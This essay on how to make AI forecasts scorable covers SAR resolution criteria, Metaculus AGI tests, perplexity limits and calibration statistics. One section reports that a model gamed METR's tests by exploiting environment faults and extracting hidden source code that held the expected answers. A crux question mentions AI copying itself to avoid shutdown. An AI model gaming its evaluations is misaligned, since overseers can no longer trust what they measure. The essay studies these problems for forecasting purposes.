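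The predictions by Altman, Amodei and Musk for 2025 also missed their deadlines, according to the Ledger. Of the five forecasts it has settled, only Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI would win olympiad gold came true, and he had given that a probability of at least 16%. The site picks attention-getting predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe AI forecasts in general. Most of these predictions also didn't include a probability, so we can't tell how overconfident the forecasters were.

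Todd is kinder to company leaders because he asks how late their predictions were. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that anything a leader promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This rule is hard to apply to longer forecasts. Something promised within two years could take up to six if delays are proportional to the length of the forecast, but at most three if leaders are never more than a year late.

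AI revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, and AI helped with more work tasks than most of the panel had predicted. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. People can start using a tool within weeks, but whether it replaces a profession also depends on customers, employers and the law.

Forecasters therefore can't fix every AI date by moving it earlier. If a forecaster's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was too late because she underestimated test scores, she has good reason to move it earlier, but much less reason to do the same with her date for the full automation of labour.

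## Tying stated probabilities to outcomes that can be checked

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, a deadline about a year away. By then, people could agree on everything the AI companies have published and still disagree about whether the forecast came true, because no company will halt its researchers' work to test how well its AI does without them. Before anyone can score the forecast, someone has to replace the milestone with a question whose answer can be checked.

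### From a milestone to a question

Other people can resolve a forecasting question if its text includes the event, the deadline, the evidence that counts, who will judge it, and what happens if the evidence never appears. The wording below is one way to do this for a SAR.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | One company's AI systems could do its AI research without people, at least as fast as a staff of the world's best researchers could do it without AI |
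| Deadline | The systems exist by 31 December 2027, and the evidence appears by 30 June 2028 |
| Source | A published assessment by METR or another outside group that has seen the company's internal records |
| Judge | The forecaster picks one judge, a critic picks another, and those two pick a third; the majority decides |
| If the source disappears | The judges use company statements and archived test results; if two of them think they can't tell, nobody scores the forecast |

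The deadline allows an extra six months for evidence because assessments are slow. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, and at that pace it couldn't finish assessing a system that appeared in December 2027 by the end of that year.

Question writers will probably need the last row. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which the scores show little. In late November, Zvi reported that an Epoch AI review of common benchmarks had found severe problems in some of them. Web pages also disappear, so AI Forecast Ledger links to archived copies of its evidence and keeps a dated history of each verdict.

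It is much better to write the rules for judging a forecast before the outcome is known. The Ledger wrote its rule for Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists ten years after he made it. It judged the prediction by what happened to radiologists' jobs, and a rule based on how accurately AI reads scans might have led to a different verdict.

### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and about 1,700 had given a date by October 2025. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests that a single system must pass.

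| Test | Requirement | Difficulty for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass for human in a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The Loebner contest last took place in 2019 |
| Pronouns | Score 90% on sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Several versions of the test exist |
| School mathematics | Beat 75% of students on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | Companies rarely publish their training data |
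| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Developers have little reason to try |

People disagree about how many of these requirements AI has met, even though the requirements look precise. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the exam, which left only the video game. But the question requires a single system that can do all four, and he named a different system for each of the three he counted.

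The conversation test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A model that fools people in casual chat may not fool a judge trying to expose it. The contest no longer exists, so Metaculus's administrators had to interpret the requirement from transcripts of past contests.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it. The question stays open until 2200, and all three will need to be replaced before then, but the early wording doesn't specify who would choose their replacements. It sensibly uses the date when someone first publicly described the successful system, so if the judges decide in 2028 that a 2027 model qualified, forecasts made in between earn nothing.

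The crowd's estimate moved from October 2027 in autumn 2025 to August 2028 in Metaculus's July 2026 list of questions, even though AI advanced quickly between those dates. Some forecasters may have concluded that nobody will bother to run the video-game test, and a later estimate for that reason would not be evidence about when capable AI will arrive. A question writer could avoid this problem by paying someone to run all four tests every six months.

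### Measuring a model that cheats

Even METR's time horizon, which seems a better yardstick because one organization measures and publishes it, is not always a single number. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three numbers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

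| Treatment of cheating | Task length completed half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. That is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring method can shift the result by about a year and a half of progress.

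Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance that the model's time horizon would be at least 24 hours. Her Brier score would be 0.09 if cheating counts as failure and 0.49 under either of the other methods. The forecast question therefore has to specify how to score cheating and which version of the tests to use. It should also specify the instructions given to the model, because METR believes they affect how often a model cheats.

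METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so estimates of long horizons depend on very few results. A forecasting question could stay open until METR publishes an estimate it trusts. Throwing out the untrustworthy estimates would be worse, because they tend to come from the most capable models.

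A question that relies on METR's findings also relies on companies giving METR access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but a forecaster should still decide in advance how the question will resolve if a company blocks a report.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

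A time horizon can also be accurate for benchmark tasks but too long for real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that AI is 80% reliable on real work only for tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend using other test scores are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure of 16 minutes already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

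Naam accepts that differences in expertise explain some of the gap. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold, which at four months per doubling cuts the lag from 20 months to seven. He also credits METR with working to make its tests more realistic, and *AI 2027* with warning that real tasks might take AI longer to master than benchmarks.

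Supporters of benchmarks could add that workplace results depend on what people ask AI to do. If researchers hand over harder work each time AI improves, its success rate can stay flat while its abilities grow. Greenblatt found that AI can complete far longer tasks when the results are easy to check, which suggests that both sets of figures may be right, for different kinds of work.

A forecast of "an 80% time horizon of one hour" would be correct by Naam's benchmark figures but wrong by his workplace figures. The workplace tasks are a better basis for forecasting the automation of research, but only the companies can measure those, and OpenAI changed its method between September and November. The question's resolution rules should either require OpenAI to recalculate the old figures with the new method or allow comparisons only between figures that use the same method.

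### Perplexity as a measure of pace

OpenAI bases its proposed limit on AI development on log-perplexity, which is the log score applied to text. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability a model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. OpenAI saw its models begin to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76, or 47%. It expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

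Per-token scores from different companies may not be comparable, because their software can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. If one company divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the models will score 0.8 and 1.0 per token. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives 0.2 for both. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting a measure of this kind.

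Companies also test their models on different texts. OpenAI uses a private snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft used the same text and tokens and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Zvi quotes Suleyman describing this access as a special case, so other companies would need a shared test that none of them had trained on.

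Perplexity also fails to reflect much of what has made AI better. OpenAI acknowledges that training a model to reason greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Using perplexity to settle forecasts over those years would have led to the conclusion that AI had hardly progressed. A company near an agreed limit could also focus on training its models to reason, so OpenAI wants the limit to depend on other measurements as well.

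Perplexity also has an unknown minimum. As models approach it, their scores will fall more slowly even if their abilities are growing faster. For now, forecasters can still use perplexity to check a narrower prediction, such as that OpenAI will report 0.70 or lower on the same text by the end of 2027. They can't yet forecast when a company will reach the proposed limit, because OpenAI has not suggested a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

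### Checking a long forecast early

Researchers can't score a forecast for 2100 in time for the score to be useful, so they look for leading indicators, which are earlier events that should change the forecast. The best indicators are reasonably likely to happen and would change the forecast a lot.

If U is the distant event and C is the indicator, the value of finding out about C is

P(C) × [P(U | C) − P(U)]² + P(not C) × [P(U | not C) − P(U)]².

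This is the improvement the forecaster expects in her Brier score for U. Learning the answer to U itself would give an expected improvement of P(U) × [1 − P(U)], so dividing the first improvement by the second gives the share of her uncertainty that C would resolve.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this kind of measure to find better questions about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person named events, usually at several successive dates, that would make extinction more or less likely, and said how much each event would change their estimate. The result is a conditional tree, in which each branch shows the forecast if an event happens.

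The interviews produced ideas such as "major progress in interpretability by 2030", which nobody could judge as worded. The researchers drafted several versions of each and looked for cases that would wrongly count as a yes or a no. For example, they turned a warning sign about AI taking over official decisions into a question with numerical thresholds. One way it can resolve yes is if AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

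Eight superforecasters then judged the questions. Those due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The answer to the best question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, would remove about 6% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. A question about restrictions on computing power would remove only 0.13%, though it might be much more informative for forecasting the date of AGI than for forecasting extinction.

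These numbers are small and come from a small group, whose members spent no more than a minute on some of the estimates. They measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. The researchers want to check this as the questions resolve in 2030. The method takes a lot of work, but others can reuse the results. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has had ten of the questions open to the public since August 2024.

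Early evidence may not settle a deep disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examines why people disagree so much about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts read, debated and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

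| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from an earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

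One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the median pair's disagreement by only 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or about 5%. If one question could settle most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, though they get much of the public discussion.

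Another approach, reciprocal scoring, replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organizers form two groups of good forecasters and score each person on how closely she predicts the other group's median. If both groups are well informed and can't communicate, the obvious way to predict the other group's answers is to work out the truth. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues tried this on questions with checkable answers, and it worked about as well as ordinary scoring.

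Reciprocal scoring has a weakness: it rewards agreement. With a squared penalty, someone who exactly predicted the superforecasters' median of 2.3% for olympiad gold would have had a perfect score, while someone who said 50% would have had a penalty of 0.23, even though AI later won gold. Forecasters have no incentive to reveal knowledge that others lack, and they aren't penalized for mistakes that both groups share. Organizers could reduce these problems by including some questions that will soon have answers and by choosing groups with different views.

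Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal test of long forecasts that wouldn't require waiting decades. Researchers would remove everything an AI knows about modern events, ask it to forecast them from an earlier date, and compare its answers with what happened. The removal would have to be very thorough, since a single remaining fact could reveal the answers.

### What counts as a substantial slowdown

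Discussions of a forecast often mention factors such as war and regulation in ways that can't be scored. Metaculus, for example, lets readers suggest and vote on "key factors" for its question about weakly general AI. In October 2025, a Chinese war against Taiwan had 27 votes and was labeled as making the date earlier. An AI studying at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, while export controls and power grid delays had none. The votes don't show how likely any of these events is or when it might happen.

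The SAR forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so outsiders need to be able to tell whether one has happened. They can't directly measure whether a company has been set back by three months, but they can count the days on which something visible has stopped. A substantial deliberate slowdown could be defined as follows.

A substantial deliberate slowdown has happened if, on at least 90 days in 2027 and before a SAR exists, at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are in one of these positions:

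- a law, government order or signed agreement bars the company from training a model with more computing power than its largest earlier one;
- the company has publicly said that it has stopped or postponed its largest training run, mainly for reasons of safety, security or public policy.

The days need not be consecutive. Judges rely on the legal text and the companies' own statements, or on matching reports by Reuters and the Associated Press if a company says nothing. The rule requires two companies because a stop at only one may barely delay AI as a whole.

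| Event in 2027 | Substantial deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI repeats its stops of 2026, at most 50 days in all | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic both stop their largest runs for the same 100 days after an accident | Yes |
| A treaty caps training runs at their present size from 1 September | Yes, with 122 days |
| The same treaty starts on 1 November | No, with 61 days |
| Lenders stop financing data centres | No |
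| A company withholds a finished model but continues training | No |
| Two companies secretly agree to go slower | No, unless someone finds out |

The treaty that starts in November shows the drawback of a fixed threshold. It would be historic, but it starts too late to have much effect on a forecast for 2027. Someone forecasting for 2030 would need a longer period and would count the treaty. Anything the definition excludes, such as the computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring, remains part of the forecast that assumes no slowdown.

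### One forecast, recorded in parts

The record below is for "SAR by the end of 2027". The probabilities are invented, and the forecaster writes them down in December 2026.

| Entry | Value | When someone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Model output, with no slowdown in the simulation | 60% | Mid-2028, if no slowdown happens |
| Adjustment for undiscovered mistakes | −6 points | With the adjusted forecast |
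| Adjustment for investors withdrawing | −2 points | With the adjusted forecast |
| Adjustment because fast progress provokes slowdowns | −2 points | With the adjusted forecast |
| SAR if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | 50% | Mid-2028, if no slowdown happens |
| Substantial deliberate slowdown | 20% | January 2028 |
| SAR if there is such a slowdown | 10% | Mid-2028, if a slowdown happens |
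| All-things-considered forecast | 42% | Through the judges' decision |
| Judges decide that a SAR existed | 34% | Mid-2028 |

The 42% is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10. The last row is lower because the judges might miss a real SAR. The forecaster thinks they would recognize a real one 75% of the time, and would wrongly see one 5% of the time if none existed, which gives 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.05 = 34%. If she published only the 42% and the judges scored her on it, she would look too confident even if she was right about the technology.

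Suppose 2027 ends without a slowdown and the judges find no SAR. If we ignore the chance that the judges are wrong, the model output gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the adjusted 50% gets 0.25, so the adjustment helped. The 20% for a slowdown gets a good score of 0.04.

If a slowdown happens, the 60% and 50% forecasts can't be scored, because they were conditional on no slowdown, but the other entries still can be. She can also be scored much sooner on signs of each driver. The table gives her probabilities of a SAR by the end of 2027, depending on what happens by 30 June.

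| Sign by 30 June 2027 | Chance | SAR forecast if it happens | SAR forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, the European Union or China passes a law capping the computing power of training runs | 4% | 18% | 43% | 1% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind halts its largest run for 30 days for safety reasons | 15% | 40% | 42% | Under 0.1% |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft cut their combined spending plans for 2027 by at least 20% | 5% | 30% | 43% | 0.3% |
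| An outside group finds a leading company improving its models at least 2.5 times as fast as before October 2025 | 30% | 65% | 32% | 9% |

Each row has to agree with the 42%. In the last row, 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.32 is about 0.42. If a forecaster's numbers don't add up like this, she has contradicted herself, and readers can point this out before any outcome is known.

If a company halted a training run for safety reasons, her forecast would hardly change, because the company might have built something alarmingly capable. A law would change it far more, but she thinks one is so unlikely by June that the question resolves little of her uncertainty. The question is still worth including because it is the only row that tests her beliefs about legislatures.

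We can't learn much about a forecaster's accuracy from one unlikely event. If she gives a law a 4% chance of passing and it doesn't pass, her Brier score is 0.0016, while someone who said 1% gets 0.0001. If 4% is the right probability, she would need 25 such forecasts to expect one law to pass. She could get more evidence by also forecasting earlier steps, such as a committee vote or a published draft, and by repeating the questions every six months.

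### What fifty forecasts can prove

Suppose the forecaster eventually has 50 settled forecasts, and gave every event a 70% chance. If the events are independent, the share that happens has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore usually see between 57% and 83% of the events happen. If the true chance was only 60%, her result would often fall in the same range. She would need about 170 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of ten points.

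AI forecasts are rarely independent, because faster progress makes many events more likely at once. The formula used earlier for like-minded forecasters also applies to events. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, 50 forecasts are worth 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about five independent ones. The standard error rises to 21 points, and even thousands of forecasts would be worth no more than five independent ones.

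A very large shared cause can produce a correlation of only about 0.2 between events. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow over the next few years. If it is fast, each event has a 90% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 50% chance. The forecaster is right to say 70% every time, and the correlation is about 0.19. But about 45 of 50 events will happen if progress is fast and about 25 if it is slow, so her correct forecasts will look too cautious in the first case and too confident in the second.

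Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions come due in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask participants how strongly the cruxes were correlated, which limits how much we can learn from the results. If one side gets ten cruxes right, it may have been right about ten separate things or only about one, the speed of AI.

A forecaster can learn more from the same number of questions by spreading them over subjects with different causes. If her 50 forecasts cover ten unrelated subjects, with five on each and a correlation of 0.2 only within a subject, they provide about as much information as 28 independent forecasts. Ten unrelated subjects are hard to find in AI, because a surprising new model can affect laws, spending and test scores in the same month. She should therefore estimate the correlations when she writes the questions, so that she can't later count her successes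 as independent and her failures as a single mistake.
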